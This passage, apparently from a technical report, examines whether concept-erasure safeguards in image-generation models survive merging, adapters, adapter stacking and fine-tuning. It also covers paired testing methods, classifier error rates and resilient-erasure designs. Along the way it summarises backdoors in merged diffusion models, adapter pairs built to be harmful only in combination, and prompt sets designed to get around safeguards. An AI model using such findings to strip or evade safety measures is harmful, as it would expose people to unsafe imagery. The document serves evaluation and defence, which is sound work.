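In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of models in equal proportions, with a backdoor in one or both models of each pair. The models were simple ones that generate small pictures or faces without a prompt. In 10 of the 14 cases, the merged model never produced the attacker's image. It did so 0.2% of the time in one case and between 48% and 100% of the time in the other three.

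All three survivors came from an attack designed to withstand merging. With the other attacks, half of the change nearly always had no effect. An erasure is also a learned change, usually not designed to withstand merging, so it too might vanish in an even merge. This argues by analogy from models that don't take prompts. Two of the three survivors were also badly damaged models. They scored about 430 for ordinary image quality, where lower is better, compared with less than 50 for merges involving the other attacks on the same small pictures.

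The backdoor results also show a threshold. In one of the damaged models, Zhang and colleagues reduced the suspect contributions in steps. The backdoor still worked every time at half the maximum reduction, 0.7% of the time at three quarters and never at the maximum.

Developers also merge models to combine erasures. A plain average of 12 models, each with a different concept erased, would keep only a twelfth of each edit. Lee and colleagues instead discarded the smaller weight changes and averaged the rest. Of the general-purpose techniques they tried for erasing a series of concepts, merging best preserved the model's other abilities. They warn that each edit needs a large enough share of the merge to keep its concept above its own threshold.

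Two methods combine adapters that each erase a concept from the model. *MACE* (2024) calls a weighted sum of such adapters "naïve", and its fusion formula is meant to preserve each adapter's effect on its own target phrase. *Z-Erase* (2026) describes merging separate erasing adapters in a newer transformer model without retraining, and attributes this to the nearly right angles between the adapters' changes. A merge can thus preserve safeguards if its maker knows about them and tests each one, but someone who averages two checkpoints because the pictures look good may do neither.

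### Adapters on a different base

Loading an adapter adds its changes to the base model's weights without averaging. If A is the adapter's change, loading it on an erased base gives W₀ + E + A, which keeps the whole erasure. Loading the same file on the original base produces no error message but gives W₀ + A, which has no erasure, even if the adapter was trained on the erased model.

An adapter trained on a safety-tuned model can even make the original base model less safe. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used the same five photographs of sneakers to train two adapters, one on a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and one on the original. When each adapter was applied to the original model, 62% of the images were harmful with the first and 32% with the second.

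They think the first adapter learned to counteract the safety edit, E, as well as to draw sneakers. Its change can be written as A = T + U, where T draws the sneakers and U cancels part of E in the safety-tuned model. The original model has no edit to cancel, so U pushes it past its starting point, towards more harmful output. The numbers come from a single set of photographs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

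A larger experiment in the same study supports the explanation. Kim and colleagues stored the erasure as an adapter and combined it with style adapters trained on three collections of harmless anime-style pictures. They trained some style adapters with the erasure attached and others on the original model, adding the erasure afterwards. The table gives the percentage of images with exposed body parts, averaged over the three collections. The figure for the original model alone was 56.5%.

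| Erasure method | Erasure alone | Style adapter trained with the erasure attached | Style adapter trained on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| SDD | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |

Both combinations have weights of the form W₀ + E + A and contain the whole erasure, so the difference must come from what the style adapters learned. A reviewer who knows only that the edit is still in the weights can't tell whether the rate is 1.8% or 29.1%. Training the adapters separately worked less well for other harmful content, where the rate of inappropriate images rose from 41.4% with the ESD erasure alone to 48.7% with the separately trained adapters and 66.6% with the other adapters.

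These results suggest that a developer could distribute an erasure as a separate file. In *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed erasing adapters to work on many base models. Other research on moving adapters between base models has mostly examined whether the style carries over. *LoRA-X* (2025) addresses the practical problem that an adapter depends on its base model, which may be updated. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares transferred style adapters with ones trained directly on the new base model.

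The choice of base model can matter a good deal for safety. In Chen and colleagues' tests, unprotected adapters for pixel art had a nudity score of 0.28 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but 0.55 and 0.59 on two popular community derivatives of it. A test on the official base could therefore make an adapter look safer than it is in practice.

### Several adapters at once

With two adapters at strengths s₁ and s₂, an erased model has the weights

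W₀ + E + s₁A₁ + s₂A₂

The edit is again present in full, but the adapters' side effects can add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that an erasure fails once other changes cancel 30% of it, and that each of two adapters cancels 20%. Either adapter would pass a test alone, but together they would break the erasure. The thresholds that Lee and colleagues found make this plausible.

Chen and colleagues edited a style adapter to suppress nudity, then tested it on one of the community derivatives in combination with popular adapters from Civitai. They may have built each combination by adding one more adapter to the previous one.

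| Combination | Nudity score, unedited adapter | Nudity score, edited adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Style adapter alone | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| First addition | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Second addition | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Third addition | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Fourth addition | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Fifth addition | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The edit held up well in the first two combinations. The last three are weak evidence because even the unedited adapter produced little nudity in them. The researchers call their procedure weight averaging, but they gave every adapter a strength of 1, which makes it a plain sum. The results are therefore evidence that the edit can survive stacking with other adapters, but they do not show what happens when a merge dilutes it.

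Stacking adapters can also cause problems unrelated to erasure. *Stylus* (Luo, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reports that combining several can lower image quality, override concepts the model already had and introduce unwanted biases. Averaging adapters for different people often blends the people's features, according to *Modular Customization of Diffusion Models via Blockwise-Parameterized Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025). A model trained on pictures of one man may also draw someone very like him when the prompt says only "man". A stack containing a real man's adapter could therefore reproduce his likeness for a user who never typed his name.

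*DyME* (2025) lists ways that programs combine adapters, which include adding them all to the weights, averaging them, and switching between them from one denoising step to the next. Averaging would dilute an adapter that erases a concept, and switching would leave it inactive for some steps. The same files could therefore be safer in one program than in another, though this is an inference from how the options work.

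An attacker can design adapters that are harmful only in combination. *LoRango* (2026) describes pairs that look harmless and useful separately but redirect the image when a user loads both. The attack succeeded 97.9% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL, compared with 2.8 to 4.6% for single adapters. Someone has to build such pairs deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how common they are. But testing each adapter separately can't establish that a combination is safe. A hub can't test every combination either, since 1,000 adapters make 499,500 pairs. A moderator could start with the combinations that adapter makers recommend on their pages.

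### What to ask about a merge

A reviewer needs the full list of a merged model's parents, including any adapters the maker merged into it. The maker's description is a starting point, but Luo and colleagues found that many adapter descriptions on hubs were inaccurate, misleading or missing, so it is worth comparing the weights too.

The next detail is each parent's share, which the reviewer can estimate by regression if the maker hasn't published it. Some makers use different shares in different layers, in which case the share in the layers that the erasure changed is what matters. The reviewer should also find out which parent supplied the text encoder, since part of a model's protection can lie there.

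Finally, the reviewer should look up the exact release behind each parent and list its safeguards. For an erasure, the entries could be:

| Lineage | Part of the edit left, by arithmetic | Entry until someone tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents descend from the erased release | All | "Inherited", with the usual allowance for later training |
| Only one parent descends from it | That parent's share | "Diluted, effect unknown" |
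| Adapter on the erased release | All | "Inherited", noting which base the adapter was trained on |
| Adapter on a base without the erasure | None | "Not inherited" |

The entry for the hobbyist's merge is "diluted to half, effect unknown". The badger adapter has no erasure of its own, so its entry depends on the model it is used with. The entry is the same as the merge's when someone uses the adapter on that merge, and "not inherited" when they use it on Alder 1.0.

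## Testing a derivative against its base

Lineage and arithmetic alone cannot settle some entries, such as "inherited, probably weakened" for the watercolour model and "diluted to half, effect unknown" for the hobbyist's merge. To replace these with measurements, a reviewer needs to run a paired test, generating images from the base model and the derivative with the same prompts, random seeds and settings, then comparing each matching pair.

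### Setting up the pairs

The reviewer should compare the derivative with the exact release it came from. For a merge, they should run each parent that still exists. For an adapter, they should run the model people will use it with, once with the adapter and once without.

*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares four models: the original, the original with an edit, the original with fine-tuning, and the original with the edit followed by the fine-tuning. In the Alder example, these would be Alder 1.0, Alder 1.1, a copy of 1.0 trained on the illustrator's watercolours, and her actual model. The copy of 1.0 shows what training on the watercolours does without the erasure. If it makes nude figures more common there too, a rise in nudity in her model doesn't necessarily mean that the erasure has weakened. Only someone with the training images can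 make that copy, so a developer is more likely than a hub moderator to be able to test all four models.

The reviewer should run both models with the same seed, which is the number the software uses to generate the starting noise. Two models with similar weights often produce similar compositions from the same seed, which makes it easier to attribute a difference to the change in weights. The image size, the number of denoising steps and the guidance scale (how strongly the software pushes the picture towards the prompt) should also stay the same. Some makers recommend their own settings or a trigger word that activates what the model learned. A test at the base's defaults could miss that behaviour, so the reviewer should repeat it with the maker's recommendations applied to both models.

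The test needs a set of harmless prompts and a set of policy-sensitive ones. The harmless prompts show whether unwanted content appears when nobody asks for it. Taking the sensitive prompts from published benchmarks spares the reviewer from writing harmful ones and lets other people repeat the test. I2P has 4,703 prompts covering subjects such as hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. ViSU covers similar subjects, and Ring-A-Bell contains prompts that researchers designed to get around safeguards. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) used all of I2P and 300 safe prompts on FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, so the two-set design also works on fairly recent models. Neither set should ask for sexual images of children, but the test can use a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did.

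The reviewer should count how many pairs changed in each direction, because the totals don't show this. Suppose 500 prompts give 60 unsafe images from the base and 75 from the derivative. Those totals could mean that 15 pairs turned unsafe and none turned safe, or that 60 turned unsafe and 45 turned safe. If the new weights made no difference to safety, each changed pair would be equally likely to go either way. A split as uneven as 15 to 0 would then occur about once in 16,000 tests, and one as uneven as 60 to 45 about once in six. Only the 15 to 0 split is good evidence of a weakened safeguard. Images from the same prompt aren't independent, so if the reviewer uses several seeds per prompt, it is safer to count prompts than images.

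### A small test with human judges

He and colleagues used UCE to suppress unsafe content in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1 [schnell], then fine-tuned the edited models. They trained the edited Stable Diffusion model on 1,220 pictures in the style of the manga series Naruto, using full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. They ran 50 prompts from I2P with the same seed on every model, and people labelled the images.

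| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blocked by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, original | 37 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| FLUX.1, edited | 43 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| FLUX.1, fine-tuned only | 38 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| FLUX.1, edited, then fine-tuned | 40 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion, original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Stable Diffusion, edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion, edited, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
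| Stable Diffusion, edited, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion, edited, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

On FLUX.1, the edit reduced unsafe images from 11 to 3, and fine-tuning brought them back up to 7. The model that was fine-tuned without the edit produced 9, so the edit's advantage shrank from 8 images to 2. The direction fits the experiments on concept resurgence, but the sample is small. If only four pairs changed and all four turned unsafe, chance alone would give a split that uneven one time in eight.

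The study also reports that 12 of the 43 safe FLUX.1 images changed category after fine-tuning. If its totals are right, at most ten could have changed, because only ten images were outside the safe category afterwards. Some of those became "undecided" rather than unsafe. The totals are the better figures to quote.

The Stable Diffusion result is harder to interpret because the safety checker replaced seven of the edited model's pictures with black images, which nobody could label. The edited model produced 2 unsafe pictures if none of the seven was unsafe, and 9 if all of them were. If it produced 9, full fine-tuning would have reduced the number to 8 and DoRA to 5. Only LoRA increased the number under both assumptions, to at least 11.

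He and colleagues treat the drop in blocked images as a further loss of safety, reasoning that the checker now misses images it should block. That may be partly true if the checker is worse at recognising nudity in manga drawings, but some of the images may have become harmless. A test should record the checker's results separately from the human labels, so that a change in the checker's behaviour isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

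Another weakness of their summary measure is that it is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether safety rose or fell. Full fine-tuning raised the number of safe images from 36 to 39, which the measure records as a change of 3, the same as a fall of 3. A reviewer should report the direction.

The four authors measured their agreement on a sample of 20 images and got a Fleiss' kappa of 0.717, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is a good result, although the sample is small.

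### How often classifiers are wrong

People can't label thousands of images for every upload, so larger tests rely on automatic classifiers. These produce false positives (harmless images flagged as unsafe) and false negatives (unsafe images missed), and the balance between the two varies widely.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested the classifiers that most erasure studies rely on. On images from Stable Diffusion, NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, was right 99.6% of the time when it flagged something, but it found only 56.9% of the nude images. If it flags 10% of a model's images, the true share is closer to 17%. Q16, a more general classifier of harmful images, found only 5.8% of the nude images, so a test that relied on it alone could pass a model that still produces many of them.

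Classifiers for other subjects also missed many objects. ResNet-50, a standard object classifier, recognised 70% of the generated parachutes and 76% of the churches. An erasure study that uses it will count some objects as erased when they are plainly in the picture.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker matched the human labels 59.0% of the time, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion 73.5%, and a commercial moderation service 89.2%. By checking the classifiers first, the researchers could choose the best one, and a reviewer can do the same with modest effort.

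For SPQR, Alam and colleagues' benchmark of benign fine-tuning, the judges are NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier built on a vision-language model. Alam and colleagues report that this pipeline has 10% false positives and 11% false negatives. If p is the true share of unsafe images, the share that the pipeline flags is

q = 0.89p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.79p

A model that never produces an unsafe image would still score about 10%, and a true rise of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.9 points. These errors are tolerable in a paired test if they are the same for both models, because the constant 0.10 cancels and the reviewer can divide the difference by 0.79 to recover the true difference.

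A safety classifier's error rates may differ between a base model and its derivative if the derivative has a different style. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to gradually turn 17 photographs that classifiers had recognised as unsafe into oil paintings, keeping the content. NudeNet, Q16 and a third classifier, all trained on real photographs, generally missed more of the images as the style grew stronger. A classifier trained on generated images did better on generated images than on real ones, so the problem depends on which classifier is used.

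A shift like this can reverse the result of a test. Suppose that 20% of the base model's images are unsafe and the pipeline has the error rates above, so it flags 25.8% of them. The derivative paints in watercolour, 30% of its images are unsafe, and the pipeline now misses 40% of those instead of 11%. It flags

0.60 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.25

or 25%. The derivative is half as likely again to produce an unsafe image, yet it scores slightly better than its base.

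Human reviewers therefore need to check a sample of images from each model, without knowing which model made which image. The sample should include images that the classifier passed, since checking only flagged images would find false positives but not false negatives. Pairs in which the classifier flagged only one image deserve the most attention because they determine the result. The reviewers can then estimate the classifier's error rates separately for each model and correct the totals.

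Human labels are imperfect too. Qu and colleagues report that three annotators labelled nearly 13,000 images in 11 categories for *UnsafeBench* and reached a kappa of only 0.47. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as unsafe, and a written policy with examples can reduce it.

### The SPQR experiments

SPQR stands for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness. Alam and colleagues applied it to eleven methods for making Stable Diffusion 1.5 safer. Six (ESD, UCE, MACE, EraseDiff, SalUn and SHS) also appear in the MIT study of concept resurgence. The others are RECE, which refines UCE; SPM, the erasing adapters of Lyu and colleagues; FMN, which reduces the model's attention to a concept; and AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which train the model to withstand adversarial prompts.

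They fine-tuned each model at three strengths. The lightest used rank 8 LoRA adapters for 1 to 3 passes through the data, the middle one changed only the cross-attention layers for 3 to 8 passes, and the heaviest changed the whole denoising network for 10 to 20. The data were of three kinds:

- about 5,000 everyday photographs with captions from COCO, a standard collection;
- COCO pictures with captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, about 5,000 per language;
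- specialised images, with about 5,000 artworks and 5,000 medical scans and skin photographs.

The table gives the robustness score R, which is higher when the safeguard holds up better. The multilingual and specialised columns are averages.

| Method | Full, general | Cross-attention, general | LoRA, general | Full, multilingual | Full, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
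| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| EraseDiff | 0.726 | 0.692 | 0.942 | 0.502 | 0.865 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.619 | 0.571 | 0.363 | 0.604 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
| SHS | 0.477 | 0.712 | 0.960 | 0.464 | 0.822 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 | 0.340 | 0.826 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
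| FMN | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

RECE and UCE did best overall, while FMN and AdvUnlearn did worst in every setting. Training with captions in other languages weakened most methods more than training with English captions. ESD's score fell from 0.684 to 0.291, even though the images came from the same collection. Fine-tuning a model for Arabic or Hindi speakers may therefore weaken its safety more than fine-tuning it on English captions.

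Fine-tuning on specialised data appears to reduce safety the least, but half of this scenario is artwork, including cartoons, ink drawings and oil paintings. NudeNet, one of the two tools used to judge the images, misses more nudity in oil paintings. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore be classifier error, though nobody has measured how much.

ESD and UCE ranked in the same order on newer base models. After full fine-tuning on general data, ESD scored 0.688 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.682 on FLUX, while UCE scored 0.937 and 0.910. The multilingual weakness also recurred, with ESD scoring 0.308 and 0.315 on the two models.

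### What the robustness score means

Alam and colleagues describe a "safety collapse" after benign fine-tuning. Their formula, applied to their own scores, gives a much milder picture. It is

R = 1 / (1 + exp(d))

where d is the rise in harmfulness, the difference that they write as Δh. If harmfulness doesn't change, d is 0 and R is 0.5. A score above 0.5 therefore means that the model became safer. To recover the change from a published score, solve for d:

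d = ln((1 − R) / R)

FMN's 0.149 gives ln(0.851 / 0.149) ≈ 1.74, and ESD's 0.684 gives about −0.77, a fall. The starting harmfulness can be calculated from the safety score S, which is 1 − h/100, where h is the harmfulness score. FMN's S of 0.884 means that it started with a harmfulness score of 11.6 out of 100.

| Method | Harmfulness before, out of 100 | Change implied by R | Harmfulness after |
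|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 6.2 | −3.89 | 2.3 |
| UCE | 7.4 | −2.79 | 4.6 |
| SalUn | 0.2 | −0.97 | Below zero |
| EraseDiff | 1.2 | −0.97 | 0.2 |
| ESD | 6.4 | −0.77 | 5.6 |
| SPM | 8.0 | −0.77 | 7.2 |
| MACE | 0.4 | −0.65 | Below zero |
| SHS | 0.4 | +0.09 | 0.5 |
| STEREO | 0.8 | +0.48 | 1.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.6 | +1.67 | 12.3 |
| FMN | 11.6 | +1.74 | 13.3 |

By the formula, seven of the eleven models became safer after full fine-tuning on general data. The largest increase in harmfulness was small, from 11.6 to 13.3 points.

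The table also implies negative harmfulness, which is impossible, so something is wrong with the published numbers. SalUn's LoRA score of 1.000 is even harder to explain, because harmfulness would have to fall by at least 7.6 points for the score to round to 1.000, and SalUn started at 0.2. Harmfulness values from before and after fine-tuning would resolve this, but the appendix doesn't give them.

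The researchers may have doubled the score, so that no change gives 1 instead of 0.5. Every published score would then be possible and would mean either a rise or no change. This is a guess, and the paper's formula doesn't include this doubling. If the scores were doubled, FMN's rise would be about 2.5 points and ESD's about 0.7. The lowest score in the published tables, 0.011 for AdvUnlearn on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, would mean a rise of 5.2 points, compared with 4.5 under the printed formula.

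Another result suggests that fine-tuning did reduce safety. When Alam and colleagues applied each safety method again after fine-tuning, they recovered 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN. There would have been nothing to recover if fine-tuning had made RECE and ESD safer. Their example images also include prompts that produced safe pictures before fine-tuning and harmful ones afterward. So the collapse may have happened, but the scores don't establish it. A reviewer who cites SPQR should cite the ranking of the methods rather than the size of the loss.

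Harmfulness scores as low as SalUn's 0.2 are also hard to reconcile with a pipeline that wrongly flags 10% of harmless images. The validation images may have been harder to judge than typical output, or the scores may combine the two classifiers differently. In either case, rises of one or two points are small compared with the pipeline's known errors.

The formula would give almost the same score to a safeguard that weakened noticeably and one that vanished. A rise of 1 point in 100 gives a score of 0.269, a rise of 5 gives 0.007, and anything much larger rounds to zero.

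SPQR is the harmonic mean of scores for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness, so a single low score pulls it down sharply. RECE's overall score is 0.608 in the paper's text but 0.956 in its table. The difference seems to come from prompt adherence, where the lower figure uses a raw CLIP score of 0.292 and the higher one uses that score rescaled to about 0.97. With the raw score, a model with perfect safety, quality and robustness would get only about 0.62, so 0.608 is close to the maximum. Alam and colleagues tested nine variations of the scoring and the same three methods stayed on top, which is a good reason to trust the ranking.

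### Is LoRA the gentlest change?

Alam and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion, which is that LoRA generally preserves safety better than full fine-tuning but weak methods fail either way. Six methods score higher under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, RECE scores the same, and four (FMN, AdvUnlearn, SPM and UCE) score lower. UCE is not a weak method, since it ranks second under full fine-tuning, yet it drops from 0.942 to 0.819 with LoRA.

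The comparison also favours LoRA, because the adapters were trained for 1 to 3 passes through the data while full fine-tuning used 10 to 20. Part of LoRA's advantage may come from less training. A fairer comparison would match the number of passes, or how well the models learned the new material.

Robustness also fell with every increase in adapter rank when Alam and colleagues tested four methods on three base models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPM's robustness fell from 0.742 at rank 4 to 0.571 at rank 8 and 0.398 at rank 16, and UCE's fell from 0.923 to 0.819 and 0.671. An adapter's rank is visible in its file, so a moderator with a long queue could test high-rank adapters first.

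In the smaller study, LoRA produced the most unsafe images of the three fine-tuning methods. He et al. nevertheless recommend lightweight methods such as LoRA for preserving edits, mainly because of their results on edits to appearance and gender balance. They describe the set-up inconsistently, saying in one place that LoRA and DoRA trained only the text encoder and in another that both left it frozen. On this evidence, using LoRA does not justify skipping the test.

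### Why better pictures can hide lost safety

Makers usually judge a fine-tuned model by how good its pictures look and how well they follow the prompt. FID measures quality by comparing the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower score is better. The CLIP score measures how closely a picture matches its prompt. After full fine-tuning on COCO, FID improved for all eleven methods in SPQR, and no method's CLIP score fell.

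The likely reason is that many safety methods damage the model's general abilities, and ordinary training restores those abilities. EraseDiff had the worst damage and gained the most, with an FID improvement of 217. FMN and AdvUnlearn improved by 64 and 57 but had the worst robustness scores. EraseDiff's robustness was respectable despite its larger gain, so an improvement in image quality doesn't show whether a derivative has kept or lost its safety.

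A better match to the prompt can even mean that erasure has failed. If a prompt asks for nudity and an erased model draws a clothed figure, the CLIP score should be lower than if the model had drawn what was asked. But the score can't reliably detect failed erasure. When Liu and colleagues compared CLIP scores for images with and without the unwanted content, the two ranges overlapped substantially.

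FID can also get worse when nothing is wrong with the model. In He and colleagues' experiments, it rose from 40 to 71 after LoRA training on manga pictures, without any safety edit. The reference images were photographs, so the model's score got worse as it learned to draw manga. For a stylised derivative, FID is a poor measure of whether people would like the pictures.

Average scores hide losses on harmless prompts as well. According to *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), recent safety methods do nearly as well as the base model on FID and CLIP score but consistently worse on TIFA, which scores each picture using specific questions, such as how many dogs appear in response to a prompt for three. This matters for safety because a maker who finds that the safe model gets the number of dogs wrong has an ordinary reason to switch to a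 less protected one. The harmless half of a paired test should therefore include questions like these.

### What a pass leaves open

A derivative passes a paired test if it is no more harmful than its base, even if the base is unsafe. UCE left about 65% of images unsafe on one of the MIT study's tasks. If a base had that rate, a derivative that matched it would pass. The reviewer should report both models' rates and the difference, and a company adopting the derivative should set its own limit on the derivative's rate.

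The number of images tested also limits the conclusion. If none of 50 images is unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. If none of 1,000 is unsafe, it could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 images per million. These figures assume that the judges catch every unsafe image, and they apply only to prompts like those in the test.

The same model can pass or fail depending on the test prompts. After full fine-tuning, ESD's robustness was 0.684 on ViSU, 0.607 on I2P and 0.020 on Ring-A-Bell. UCE's was 0.942, 0.670 and 0.384 on the same sets. By the formula, both pass on ViSU and I2P, which contain ordinary harmful prompts, but fail on Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts are designed to get around the safeguard. A company whose users may try this needs the adversarial set. The ordinary sets are more informative for the illustrator, whose customers mostly want pictures of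 harbours.

General benchmarks are also unlikely to reveal that a derivative reproduces a particular person's likeness. An adapter trained on photographs of a private individual might behave normally on all 4,703 prompts in I2P, because none of them uses that person's name or the adapter's trigger word. The maker's description and example images on the hub are better evidence of this than any standard test.

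The result applies only to the files tested, in the arrangement tested, and not to a later version, the same adapter on another base, or a stack with a second adapter. The reviewer's entry should therefore identify the files, base, prompt sets, settings and classifier, and give the date, the human-checked error rates and the number of pairs that changed in each direction. For the watercolour model, "inherited, probably weakened" might become "tested against Alder 1.1 on I2P: 31 pairs turned unsafe, 6 turned safe".

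## Designing safeguards that survive later changes

Developers who expect others to modify a model can design its safeguards with this in mind before release. The right design depends on who will make the changes. A careless downstream developer fine-tunes the model without thinking about its safeguards, as the illustrator did with Alder. A cooperative one will take an extra step, such as loading another file, if the base model's documentation includes it in the instructions, while a hostile one wants to remove the safeguards.

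### Training an erasure to withstand fine-tuning

Most erasure methods make a model safer on the day of release and take no account of later training. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, simulate that training while they erase. Their method, ResAlign, minimises

H(θ) + αR(θ) + β[H(θ_FT) − H(θ)]

H measures how well the model with weights θ predicts the noise in unsafe images, and R measures how far its predictions for harmless prompts have moved from the original model's. θ_FT is the weights after simulated fine-tuning, and α and β set the balance between the terms. The last term penalises any return of the model's ability to generate unsafe images after that fine-tuning.

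The terms in H combine to (1 − β)H(θ) + βH(θ_FT), so β divides the weight between harm at release and harm after fine-tuning. Suppose that, on an invented scale, one candidate model scores 1 for harm at release and 9 after fine-tuning, while another scores 2 and 3. The first candidate is better under ordinary erasure. With β at 0.8, the first scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.4 and the second scores 2.8, so the second is better under ResAlign.

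The hard part is working out how a change to the released weights would affect the fine-tuned ones. Tracking every training step takes so much memory that a data-centre graphics card could manage only three steps. ResAlign instead treats the fine-tuned model as the weights θ′ that minimise

F(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

where F is the ordinary training loss on the new images. The second term keeps θ′ close to the released weights, and γ sets how closely. If the model had a single weight and F had curvature h, moving the released weight by 1 would move the fine-tuned weight by 1/(1 + γh), or 0.25 when γ is 1 and h is 3. Simpler methods assume that it moves by the full 1. In one test, that assumption left 16% of images unsafe after fine-tuning, compared with 7% for ResAlign.

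The researchers repeat the simulation with different images and training methods, and this variety accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe output. Without any simulation, 22.7% of generated images were unsafe after fine-tuning on one collection. Simulating a single kind of fine-tuning reduced this to 18.3%. Varying the images used in the simulation lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the training methods as well lowered it to 1.9%.

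The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and focused on sexual content. Li, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on small samples from two collections, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB, then ran 931 prompts from I2P. The table shows the percentage of images that NudeNet flagged, and the FID before that fine-tuning.

| Method | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
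| Original model | 36.0% | Not given | Not given | 16.90 |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.31 |
| RECE | 4.3% | 7.4% | 11.6% | Not given |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.18 |

ResAlign did best throughout, but training on DiffusionDB still raised its rate to about the level ESD had before any further training. ResAlign's advantage after training on DiffusionDB also depends on the classifier. A different classifier, used on 200 other prompts, flagged 5.5% of ResAlign's images and 8.2% of ESD's. The DiffusionDB images come from Stable Diffusion users, and the paper gives no assurance that the sample is harmless, whereas the publisher of DreamBench++ certifies that its images are. Part of the rise may therefore come from harmful images in the DiffusionDB sample.

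When Stable Diffusion 2.0, SDXL and two community models were protected with ResAlign, between 3.1% and 8.7% of their images were unsafe after LoRA training on the same collections. There are no figures for ordinary erasure on those models, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The protected version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 could still learn new subjects. After four kinds of personal fine-tuning, such as teaching it to depict a particular dog, its pictures resembled the training images about as closely as the original model's did. After the same fine-tuning, NudeNet flagged no more than 0.5% of its output on the I2P prompts.

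Image quality falls slightly on average, with FID rising from 16.90 to 18.18. The decline is much more visible on unsafe prompts, where the model often produces distorted, mosaic-like pictures, and it sometimes does the same for innocent prompts with a similar meaning. Using ESD's training objective inside ResAlign produces normal, safe pictures instead, but the unsafe rate becomes 6.1% at release and 8.2% or 11.8% after LoRA training. Developers have to choose between stronger suppression and normal pictures for people who trigger it by accident.

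Two earlier designs did less well in the same tests. Pan, Gao and colleagues designed the method in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* to resist hostile developers. With one version of it, the share of unsafe images rose from 7.9% to 22.4% and 24.7% after the two rounds of training, and its FID was 47.21. The method in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) is meant to make a model lose related harmless abilities if someone retrains it on the erased concept. Its share of unsafe images after the two rounds was 11.3% and 15.2%.

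### Restricting the direction of updates

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add a short hardening stage to a model that already has a concept erased. They choose harmless things that look like the erased concept, such as eggs, pearls and ping-pong balls for a golf ball, and record the inputs to each layer while the model draws them. The main directions in those inputs define a projection matrix P. During hardening, they remove the part of each update that lies in those directions:

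G_new = G − GP

where G is the gradient, the update that training would otherwise make to a layer. If P covers the first of two directions, a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the layer's response along the first direction stays the same.

The reasoning is that harmless training brings back an erased concept through visual features the concept shares with other things, so blocking changes to those features should prevent its return. But the published algorithm applies the projection only during the developer's own 100 hardening steps. When someone else fine-tunes the released model, ordinary software will use the whole gradient, (3, 4). The paper says hardening guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but the geometry could support that guarantee only if the next developer applied the same projection, so evidence that the erasure survives ordinary fine-tuning has to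 come from experiments.

Those experiments covered two concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers fine-tuned each model on harmless images and checked it at ten points, ending at 500 images. They counted a concept as having returned if a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of the generated pictures and the pictures matched their prompts nearly as well as the original model's did.

| Erasure | Without hardening | With hardening |
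|---|---|---|
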